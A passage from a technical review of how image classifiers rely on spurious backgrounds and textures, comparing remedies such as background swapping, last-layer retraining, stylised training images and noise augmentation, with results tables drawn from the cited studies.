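where the mask $c$ is close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere, so the random noise $z$ falls mostly on the surroundings. Networks overfitted to the noise when every batch contained it, so the researchers left it out of randomly chosen batches. They also tried a penalty on the loss gradient outside the object, which makes the network less sensitive to small changes there.

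The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of four ResNet-50s for each method. A low figure in the last column is good because it means the network relies on the object.

| Training | No noise | Noise around the object | Noise on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4 | 52.0 | 12.1 |
| Noise around the object | 73.7 | 59.2 | 11.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1 | 54.4 | 12.4 |
| Both | 75.0 | 63.9 | 9.0 |

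Using both methods added 12 points in the second column without lowering clean accuracy. However, the penalty changes the training objective, so only the second row shows the effect of altered images alone. The gain there is 7 points, with a standard deviation of more than 6 between runs. The test also adds the same kind of noise as the training, so the network may just have learned to tolerate noise. Noise tolerance can't fully explain the combined method's gain, since a network that tolerated noise everywhere would also have scored higher in the last column.

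### Swapping the background

A more direct approach is to replace the background with one that gives no information about the class. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with about 5,000 training images in each. They cut out the objects with a standard program and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random one. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the images and tested each trained model on all the versions.

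| Training images | Ordinary test images | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 40.5 |
| Same-class backgrounds | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| Random backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 14.6 |
| Ordinary, four times as many | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 43.6 |

After training on random backgrounds, the network's accuracy no longer depended on whether the background matched the object. On backgrounds alone, it did little better than the 11% expected from guessing. However, it lost almost 13 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Most of that loss probably comes from the cutting and pasting, because the network trained on same-class backgrounds lost 11 points even though its backgrounds still predicted the label. Better image editing might therefore avoid much of the loss.

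The network in the last row, trained on four times as many ordinary photographs, relied heavily on backgrounds, with accuracy 14 points lower on random backgrounds than on same-class ones. It still classified objects on random backgrounds more accurately than the network trained on such backgrounds. A network can therefore rely less on a cue and still be less accurate when that cue misleads. Collecting more photographs might be better for someone who only wants accuracy, but the comparison didn't include a network trained on four times as many photographs with random backgrounds.

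### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails when the background changes may still have learned what the object looks like. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this on Waterbirds, where the rarest of the four combinations of bird and background has only 56 training pictures. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds and measured its accuracy on the combination where it was least accurate.

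The network scored 73.8% on the usual test pictures. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. In a harsher version of the experiment, the background matched the bird in every training picture. The resulting network scored 38.4% on the usual test pictures but 94% on pictures with grey backgrounds, so it too had learned to recognise the birds.

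Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced only the network's last layer, fitting the new one on a small set of pictures in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. They did the same with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the pictures show blond men. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%.

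A new last layer can only reweight existing features, so the robust bird feature must have been there before retraining. Standard training had given the background too much weight. For cues like these, retraining mainly means reweighting features, which is quick and needs few images, but someone has to label the background in each one.

Sometimes the robust feature is missing from what the network has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, a new last layer could not identify the vehicle well. When it matched in 99% of them, the new layer did almost as well as a network trained on images without the digits.

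Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, added four artificial cues to CIFAR-10's cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time. A network trained from scratch had 0% accuracy on the worst group. Retraining its last layer on pictures with randomised cues raised this accuracy to only 19.0%, while retraining the whole network raised it to 71.3%. For a network pretrained on ImageNet and tested on bird photographs with two cues, retraining the last layer worked nearly as well as retraining the whole network (95.7% compared with 98.2%). Pretraining on varied photographs seems to supply many of the features that a new last layer needs.

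These results probably don't extend to fragile patterns inside useful features. If each unit mixes its main feature with a little of every other one, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's model, changing the weights on whole units can't separate the robust part of a unit from the fragile part.

### Fine-tuning that leaves the cue in use

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) show in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that further training on clean images often doesn't have the same effect. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images to which they had added a small box whose position indicated the class. They then trained it further on 2,500 images without boxes.

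The table shows their results when 60% of the original training images had a box. For the last column, the researchers kept the box but replaced the picture around it with an image from another class, so a high score means the network relies on the box.

| Further training | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
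| Whole network, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

All four networks have acceptable results in the first column, but the first three mostly fail when a box appears in the wrong place.

The gradient of the loss gives a simple reason. For the weight $w_{ij}$ that connects feature $j$ to class $i$ in the last layer, it is

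$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}=(p_i-y_i)\,f_j(x)$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If feature $j$ detects the box and no new image has a box, $f_j$ is zero throughout and the weight never changes. Real features are less tidy. A unit may respond to both frogs and the box that goes with frogs, which would explain why fitting a new last layer didn't solve the problem either.

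Lubana and colleagues count last-layer retraining among the methods that rely on images without the cue. That description doesn't quite fit the work of Kirichenko and colleagues, whose balanced Waterbirds images all had backgrounds, half of them misleading. Giving weight to the background raised the loss on those images, so training reduced that weight. The two results are compatible and suggest that the cue should stay in the training images but stop predicting the label, much as in the two-feature example.

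Other results in the same studies also suggest that pictures showing the robust feature as clearly as possible, with nothing around it, prepare a network poorly for pictures with backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues' network trained only on birds against grey scored 75.2% on the worst group of ordinary Waterbirds pictures, while one trained on balanced backgrounds scored 91.9%. Xiao and colleagues' network trained on objects against black correctly classified only 35.9% of objects on random backgrounds. That was half the score of the network trained on random backgrounds and well below that of the one trained on ordinary photographs.

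Fine-tuning on images without the cue can work if the learning rate is large, but Lubana and colleagues warn that this is likely to damage the features worth keeping. Fine-tuning also worked when every original training image had a box, because the network had learned nothing else it could use. Their method, in the last row of the table, adds two terms to the loss. One pushes the parameters away from the original solution, and the other makes the network represent images with and without boxes similarly. The method needs images of both kinds and, like the gradient penalty, changes the objective as well as the data. It only partly succeeded on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where accuracy was 65.0% when the box was correct and 36.4% when it was random.

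### Backgrounds and adversarial robustness

To explain why adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds, Moayeri and colleagues analyse a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from $\langle x,\theta\rangle$, the weighted sum of its features. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can raise the squared error to

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\big(y-\langle x+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-\langle x,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

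Adversarial training therefore favours small weights, and the attack determines how their size is measured. Suppose the object and the background predict $y$ equally well. The model can put a weight of 1 on the object, or 0.5 on each. Against an L2 attacker, $q$ is 2, and splitting the weight reduces the length of the weight vector from 1 to about 0.71. Against an L-infinity attacker, $q$ is 1 and the length is 1 either way, so the model gains nothing by using the background. If the background feature varies on a scale ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it is enough, and the background becomes the safer feature under either attack.

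The networks mostly follow this pattern. Moayeri and colleagues fitted new last layers to their twenty adversarially trained networks using the ordinary, unbalanced Waterbirds training set. All ten L2 networks and six of the ten L-infinity networks lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the corresponding standard networks. Singla and colleagues also found that adversarially trained ResNets were somewhat less sensitive to the object, relative to its surroundings, than standard ones. This is a little awkward, because their masks come from an adversarially trained network.

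A spurious cue can make a network more accurate under attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red for five classes and slightly green for the other five, and varied how often the tint matched the class. When the test images kept the same tints, networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack. This advantage was up to four times the difference in clean accuracy. They acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it means that teaching a network to ignore a background could make it easier to attack wherever that background would have stayed reliable.

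### Generated edits

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds requires good masks and a cue that is easy to cut out. Some recent work uses image generators instead. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model to edit each picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether the real content has changed. If the classifier now predicts "smiling" but the edit altered only a copyright tag in the corner, the edited picture goes into the training set with its original label, "not smiling", without anyone having to identify the tag beforehand.

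With 1,000 training images and a cue strongly tied to the label, this method raised average accuracy across the four combinations of class and cue from 51.3% to 79.6% in the copyright-tag task. Last-layer retraining reached only 53.0%. On tissue slides in which the hospital was the cue, average accuracy rose from 55.3% to 78.7%, slightly below the 81.3% reached by a method that adjusts the network's internal representation.

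Bender and colleagues say that their method was at a disadvantage because the competing methods received perfect labels for the cue. But their method also had a lot of help in these comparisons, because its teacher was a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. They tried a human teacher only on a simple synthetic task, where it worked, while a teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance accuracy. The results also depend on the generator. Two of the three older generators they tried on the tissue slides made the classifier worse than before, and the third had no effect.

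Alavi's system proposes the cues itself. It compares images that are difficult for the network with images the network classifies confidently, uses language models to describe the differences, and tests whether editing each suspected cue changes the network's scores. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, first with exact edits from the benchmark's own tools and then with generated edits. UrbanCars has two cues, the background and a second object beside the car.

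| Benchmark | Standard training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 93.5 | 80.0 |
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5 | 98.0 | 78.9 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 |
| Spawrious, easier version | 55.1 | – | 73.2 |
| Spawrious, harder version | 34.1 | – | 46.5 |
| CelebA | 44.8 | – | 42.8 |

Generated edits helped on every benchmark except CelebA, but exact edits did much better where they were available. The generator failed to change the cue more often than it damaged the object, and only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the automatic check altered the background type. Edits that change the object by mistake are rare but can do a lot of harm. When Alavi randomised only the background in the watermarked bird pictures and let 5% of the edits swap in the wrong kind of bird, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

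### Cues that nobody targeted

Training a network to ignore one cue can make it more vulnerable to another. In Alavi's linear model, the cues' contributions add up. Suppose that the object contributes 2 points towards the right class, the background 3 and a watermark 2.5. With a misleading watermark and a normal background, the total is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the classifier is right. After the classifier is trained to ignore the background, the total is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and it is wrong because the background no longer offsets the watermark. When the background and watermark both mislead, the same training raises the total from −3.5 to −0.5, so the worst case improves.

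Alavi also found that randomising one cue in training photographs lowered accuracy when a different cue was misleading. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. The drop was much larger on the cats and dogs with eight artificial cues. When only four of the cues were randomised in training, accuracy on pictures in which only the other four were misleading fell by 42.4 points on average. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such pictures and improved in none.

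Kirichenko and colleagues' retraining on random backgrounds improved results only slightly on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions in which the background isn't the main difficulty. Bender and colleagues' method helped even when they added no artificial correlation. They attribute this to other cues that nobody had listed. Their generator can find such cues because it searches for whatever changes the classifier's answer, but the teacher still has to recognise each false edit.

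So the design corrects a model's reliance only on cues that a person or program has identified. The method in *Inference Dynamics* (2026) corrects the network while it processes an image, but it still needs a mask that marks the cue. A better search of the training data won't always identify the unreliable cue either, because when two features both predict the label, the data alone may not show which will still predict it elsewhere. A person can identify the water behind a drake as the unreliable feature, but can't point out the faint patterns that attackers use.

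## Training on images whose texture has been replaced

Researchers can cut away a background because it is separate from the object, but texture is part of the object. Fur is useful evidence that something is a cat, but a network that depends on it may fail on a drawing of a cat or a photograph in which noise hides the fur. One remedy is to retrain the network on images whose texture no longer indicates the class. This helps networks cope with some kinds of image damage, though probably not for the reason first given.

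### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 broad classes. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another. One of the resulting images shows the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Four standard networks had correctly classified every source picture, so a failure to recognise the original cat or elephant skin couldn't explain their answers on the combined images.

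Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

The answer "cat" counts towards $N_{\text{shape}}$, "elephant" counts towards $N_{\text{texture}}$, and other answers count towards neither. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 and 42.9% for AlexNet, the most shape-biased of the four networks. All four were convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

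The result depends on which cue competes with shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had found a strong shape bias in 15 ImageNet networks, but it tested shape against colour.

The ratio can also mislead because it leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape for 11.7% of the conflict pictures and the texture for 48.4%, which makes its shape bias 19.5%. About 40% of its answers matched neither cue. When they ran half the training pictures through an edge filter, shape bias rose to 24.8%, but the share of shape answers rose only to 12.8%. Shape bias rose mostly because the network gave fewer texture answers.

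### Repainting ImageNet

To make texture useless for classification, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A repainted lemur keeps its outline, but its fur becomes brushstrokes that are just as likely to appear on a truck. They made the cue-conflict test pictures with a different style-transfer method, so a network couldn't do well on the test just by getting used to the quirks of one method.

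They checked that the texture was gone by training a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its first five guesses included the right class for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 10.0% of the repainted ones, on which an unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

Training on the repainted images raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The researchers started from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet, because this worked better than starting from scratch.

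Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) later tested these networks further in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* The table combines their results with those of Geirhos and colleagues. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of images classified correctly. The figures for stylised pictures use only the 16 broad classes. Corruption error is the average error on 15 kinds of image damage, measured relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

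| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Stylised pictures | Attack, L-infinity 0.5/255 | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 37.1 | 18.4 | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2 | 90.9 | 12.3 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6 | 91.0 | 22.5 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ordinary | 76.7 | 45.0 | 21.2 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement on damaged images to reliance on shape, which noise and snow disturb less than texture. The second row fits this explanation poorly. The network trained only on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%, but its corruption error was slightly higher than the original network's. It handled noise better but did much worse on blurred and brightened images. However, its accuracy on clean images was lower to begin with, and on Gavrikov and Keuper's figures it kept 66% of that accuracy on corrupted images, while the original network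 kept 54%.

Training on ordinary and stylised pictures together worked much better. Further training on ordinary photographs alone then raised clean accuracy slightly above the original network's, but it also undid more than half of the improvement in corruption error. Accuracy on stylised pictures fell from 91% to 45%. Texture predicts the label in ordinary photographs, so training on them can lead the network to rely on texture again. Anyone who retrains a classifier this way would need to keep stylised pictures in the training data until the end.

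The shape explanation also fits poorly with how the networks perform as a basis for object detection, which means finding objects in a picture as well as naming them. On a standard test, the original network scored 70.7 and the network trained only on stylised pictures scored 70.6. The jointly trained network scored 74.0, and further training on ordinary photographs raised this to 75.1.

Replacing texture gave almost no protection against an attacker. The budget in the table is a sixteenth of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, yet every stylised network got fewer than a quarter of the attacked images right. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s with L-infinity training budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255 scored between 53% and 66%. Each step of Gavrikov and Keuper's attack was four times as long as the whole budget, so a finer attack might lower all these figures. Replacing texture probably protected so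 little because texture and fragile features aren't the same thing. A zebra's stripes, for example, are texture, but changing each colour value by a few levels can't remove them.

### Milder changes to the images

To find out where the preference for texture comes from, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on conflict pictures, with either the shape or the texture as the label. The networks had no particular difficulty learning shape, which suggested that the preference comes mostly from training on ImageNet.

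Part of the bias towards texture comes from random cropping, a standard augmentation that may keep as little as 8% of the picture. A small crop of a cat often contains plenty of fur but little of the outline. Training a ResNet-50 on only central crops raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%. Colour distortion, blur and noise each raised shape bias by about 6 to 11 points.

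These effects were cumulative. With all three changes plus larger crops and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2% and the share of shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3%. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, while ordinary accuracy fell to 71.1%.

Most of the improvement on sketches came before the large rise in shape bias. Colour distortion alone brought sketch accuracy to 28.1% without lowering ordinary accuracy, while shape bias was only 25.8%. Adding blur and noise brought sketch accuracy to 29.8% and shape bias to 36.1%. The remaining steps raised shape bias by another 26 points but sketch accuracy by less than one point.

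Some loss of ordinary accuracy may be unavoidable, because ImageNet includes many dog breeds with similar shapes. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) tried to induce shape bias without changing the images. They spread out the points that a network's pooling layers compare, so that each output covers a wider area, and retrained only the last layer. Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on traffic signs and from 92.9% to 93.4% on silhouettes, but fell from 54.5% to 53.6% on sketches and from 71.5% to 58.7% on dog breeds. A network whose convolution filters had been spread out before training gained 3 points on sketches and lost 26.5 on dog breeds.

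Sawada and colleagues infer the shift towards shape from these scores and did not run a cue-conflict test. Spreading out the pooling points in a trained network may instead have damaged some of its features. Even so, the results agree with Hermann and colleagues' suggestion that some classes are hard to tell apart without texture.

### Separating shape from variety

Repainting photographs makes their texture uninformative and also gives the network much more varied pictures to learn from. Either change could explain why joint training helped with corrupted images. To separate them, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures that kept the shapes but had no painted styles (*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*).

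The researchers used an edge detector to turn photographs from 20 ImageNet classes into edge maps, white lines on black that show shape but almost no texture. They also painted styles onto some of the edge maps, and blended some of the painted maps in equal parts with the original photographs. They trained most of the ResNet-18s first on one kind of altered picture, then on a mix of that kind and ordinary photographs. All the ResNet-18s ended with about 87% accuracy on ordinary test images.

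The table gives the numbers of shape and texture answers on 100 conflict pictures, the shape bias calculated from those numbers with the formula above, and the average accuracy on 15 kinds of corruption.

| Altered training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
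| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Networks trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape-based answers as networks given ordinary training, but were slightly less accurate on corrupted images. Training on the blended pictures gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images and the fewest shape-based answers of any altered set. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the varied styles made the networks more robust and that the higher shape bias was mostly a by-product.

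Ranking the networks by their number of shape answers puts the edge-map network ahead of the one trained on stylised photographs. The usual ratio, which divides shape answers by shape and texture answers combined, reverses that order because the network trained on stylised photographs hardly ever chose the texture. This makes the result a little less striking, but the conclusion still holds, because an increase in shape bias from 22% to 75% gave no robustness and the most robust network ranked fifth of the six in shape bias.

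Another weakness of the comparison is that the two kinds of altered picture had different weights in training. Edge maps lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs when the two were mixed, so the researchers gave edge maps only a hundredth of the usual weight in the second stage of training. They gave stylised photographs full weight. Some of the gap in robustness may therefore come from this difference, but it wouldn't explain how the edge-map network could have so much shape bias and so little robustness.

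The pattern held for larger networks and more classes. With 200 classes, training on edge maps and then stylised photographs gave 337 shape answers on 880 conflict pictures, compared with 273 for stylised photographs alone. But accuracy on corrupted images was lower, 47.7% compared with 52.4%. Ordinary training gave 90 shape answers and 35.8% accuracy on corrupted images. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings, so the training images don't have to look strange to help.

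Mummadi and colleagues also found that an ordinary network already contains much of what it seems to learn from the altered pictures. When they kept all its filters fixed and adjusted only the scale and offset of each feature, using stylised photographs, shape answers on 400 conflict pictures rose from 63 to 130. Adjusting the same scales and offsets on blurred photographs raised accuracy on blurred test images from 43% to 77%. This suggests that ordinary training gives useful features too little weight, though it isn't a practical defence because the network trained on the same damage it was tested on.

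Hermann and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by fitting a linear classifier to the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-50. The classifier identified the shape in 66% of conflict pictures, compared with about 6% for guessing. As with the birds in Waterbirds, the network had learned the more reliable feature, shape, but mostly based its answers on texture.

### Comparisons across many networks

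Gavrikov and Keuper compared shape bias with performance in 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, networks with more shape bias were consistently less accurate. Excluding the adversarially trained networks, which followed a different pattern, shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy on corrupted and unusually difficult photographs. It had a moderate correlation with accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and stylised pictures, as expected, because these lack the usual textures.

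The extremes show that shape bias is only weakly linked to accuracy on corrupted images. The network trained only on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81% and classified 39.8% of corrupted images correctly, while a network trained with a modern recipe had a shape bias of 17% and classified 50.0% correctly.

*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. Across 43 networks, it reports a rank correlation of 0.79 between shape bias on the cue-conflict test and the share of accuracy that a network keeps on distorted images. But the networks range from old convolutional designs to models trained on pictures with captions, and their differences in size, design and training data could also raise both scores. Hermann and colleagues found that better ImageNet designs tended to have more shape bias, whereas raising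 shape bias within one design usually lowered accuracy. For someone retraining a given network, Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison is more relevant, although a correlation can't rule out a causal effect.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the cue-conflict test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that its textures aren't pure, because a "clock texture" made of many clocks contains round outlines and hands, and style transfer also carries over colour. They add that the texture fills the background too, which gives a network much more texture than shape to use. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons showing object shapes, which may have biased them towards shape.

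The second objection looks the strongest. Geirhos and colleagues ran a control in which the texture appeared only inside the object's outline, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker. The evidence on the icons is less clear. People told to go by texture still often chose the shape, but they were clicking on the same kind of icons.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted the shapes of parts as well. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the untouched pictures. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions.

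| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence. But in the same tests, networks trained on medical images generally depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Replacing the texture in satellite images would therefore probably remove much of the information the network needs.

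The comparison between shape and texture isn't fair, however, because the filters differ in strength. In the researchers' own measurements, at almost the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of a picture's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of its shape. A network that relied equally on both would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling. The researchers acknowledge that their filters only reduce a cue and can add artefacts, such as false edges between shuffled squares.

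Heinert and colleagues also separated the cues but got nearly the opposite result. To keep shape, they spread colour along the edges in a picture but hardly across them, until the fine detail disappeared. To keep texture, they divided the picture into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a randomly chosen piece of the same picture. A ResNet101 classified 32.6% of the shape pictures correctly and 84.8% of the texture pictures.

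They turn the two accuracies, $Q_S$ for shape and $Q_T$ for texture, into a new measure of shape bias:

$$S_{\text{cd}}=\frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s+Q_T/t}$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the average accuracies across all the networks compared, roughly 0.58 and 0.85. For the ResNet101, the two terms are 0.57 and 0.99, so $S_{\text{cd}}$ is 0.36. A score above 0.5 means only that a network leans towards shape more than the average network does. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, scores 0.56 even though it is more accurate on the texture pictures (96.9%) than on the shape pictures (83.8%).

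### Why the tests disagree

A conflict test measures which cue has more influence on a network's answer, and a removal test measures whether the network can still classify images correctly without a cue. Suppose a cat's outline adds 2 points to the score for "cat", its fur adds 3, and no other class scores more than 1. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" wins by 3 to 2. If the fur is smoothed away, "cat" still wins by 2 to 1. The network gives texture more weight than shape but can classify the cat without the fur. Similarly, people nearly always choose shape over texture, but cutting an image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces hardly affects their accuracy.

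This can't explain the disagreement between the two removal studies. They disagree partly because Heinert and colleagues' filters removed much more of the texture than Burgert and colleagues' did. The results on shuffled pictures are harder to reconcile. The pieces were similar in size (32 cells and 36 squares), but one network got 85% of the pictures right and the other kept 28% of its accuracy. The networks and their training differed, which matters a good deal given the gap between the two ResNet-50s in the table above. The method of shuffling matters too. When Heinert and colleagues replaced their irregular cells with an 8 by 8 grid, the rank correlation between their measure and the cue-conflict test fell from 0.91 to 0.27.

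The studies also define shape and texture differently. A piece of a shuffled picture can be large enough to contain an eye or a wheel, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. In the other study, a network that recognises the eye is counted as using texture. Both results are compatible with a network that relies heavily on small, local patterns. None of these tests measures whether such patterns are robust to an attacker.

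For predicting robustness to distortion, preference seems to be the less useful thing to measure. Heinert and colleagues also averaged each network's accuracy on the shape and texture pictures and divided by its accuracy on the originals:

$$R_{\text{cd}}=\frac{Q_S+Q_T}{2\,Q_O}$$

where $Q_O$ is accuracy on the original pictures. This had a rank correlation of 0.95 with robustness to distortion, compared with 0.71 for $S_{\text{cd}}$. A close match is partly to be expected, because the shape and texture pictures are themselves distorted. But it suggests that the networks that cope best are those that can use either cue when the other is missing, whichever one they prefer.

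## Training on noisy, blurred and mixed images

The results of Mummadi and colleagues suggest that stylised pictures help mainly because they are varied. Noise, blur and small rotations also add variety, and a program can apply them to any photograph with very little computation. These edits raise accuracy on many kinds of damaged image, but it is much less clear whether they change the features a network learns.

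### Low and high frequencies

Any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns, from broad ones (low spatial frequencies) to fine ones (high spatial frequencies). In a photograph of a ginger cat on a grey sofa, the low frequencies carry the large orange patch against the grey, which is what remains after heavy blurring. The high frequencies carry the whiskers, the fur and the sofa's weave, where brightness changes from one pixel to the next.

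Blobs of colour and fine detail both predict an image's label. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was over 30% when only blobs of colour remained, and about 50% when only fine detail that people could hardly see remained.

They hypothesize that augmentation shifts a network's reliance between high and low frequencies. Random noise changes all frequencies about equally, but photographs are weak in the high ones, so noise obscures those first. A network trained on noisy pictures should therefore rely more on low frequencies. This would help against noise and blur, which mostly damage fine detail, but hurt in fog or low contrast, which mostly alter broad patches of brightness.

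The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly in some of Yin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set. AutoAugment is a mixture of edits that a search program chose to improve accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast edits because CIFAR-10-C includes them.

| Test images | Standard training | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
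|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Changed contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average, 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, and so does a more direct test. Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed strength to the test images at only the lowest frequencies. The standard network made less than half as many errors as either the network trained with noise or the one trained with attacks. With high-frequency noise, those two networks did far better than the standard one.

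The explanation works less well for low frequencies. If it were complete, training on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog should help in fog, but it lowered accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily but needs low ones, because they are strongest in photographs. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) adds that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

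Frequency doesn't separate robust features from fragile ones either. When Yin and colleagues ran PGD against the standard network, the perturbations spread over all frequencies, but they were mostly low-frequency when the target was the adversarially trained network. This helps explain why defences that remove fine detail, such as JPEG compression, have failed.

### Mixing chains of simple edits

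If each edit helps against some corruptions and hurts against others, the obvious response is to use many of them. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, do this by blending several edited copies of a picture with the original:

$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x)$$

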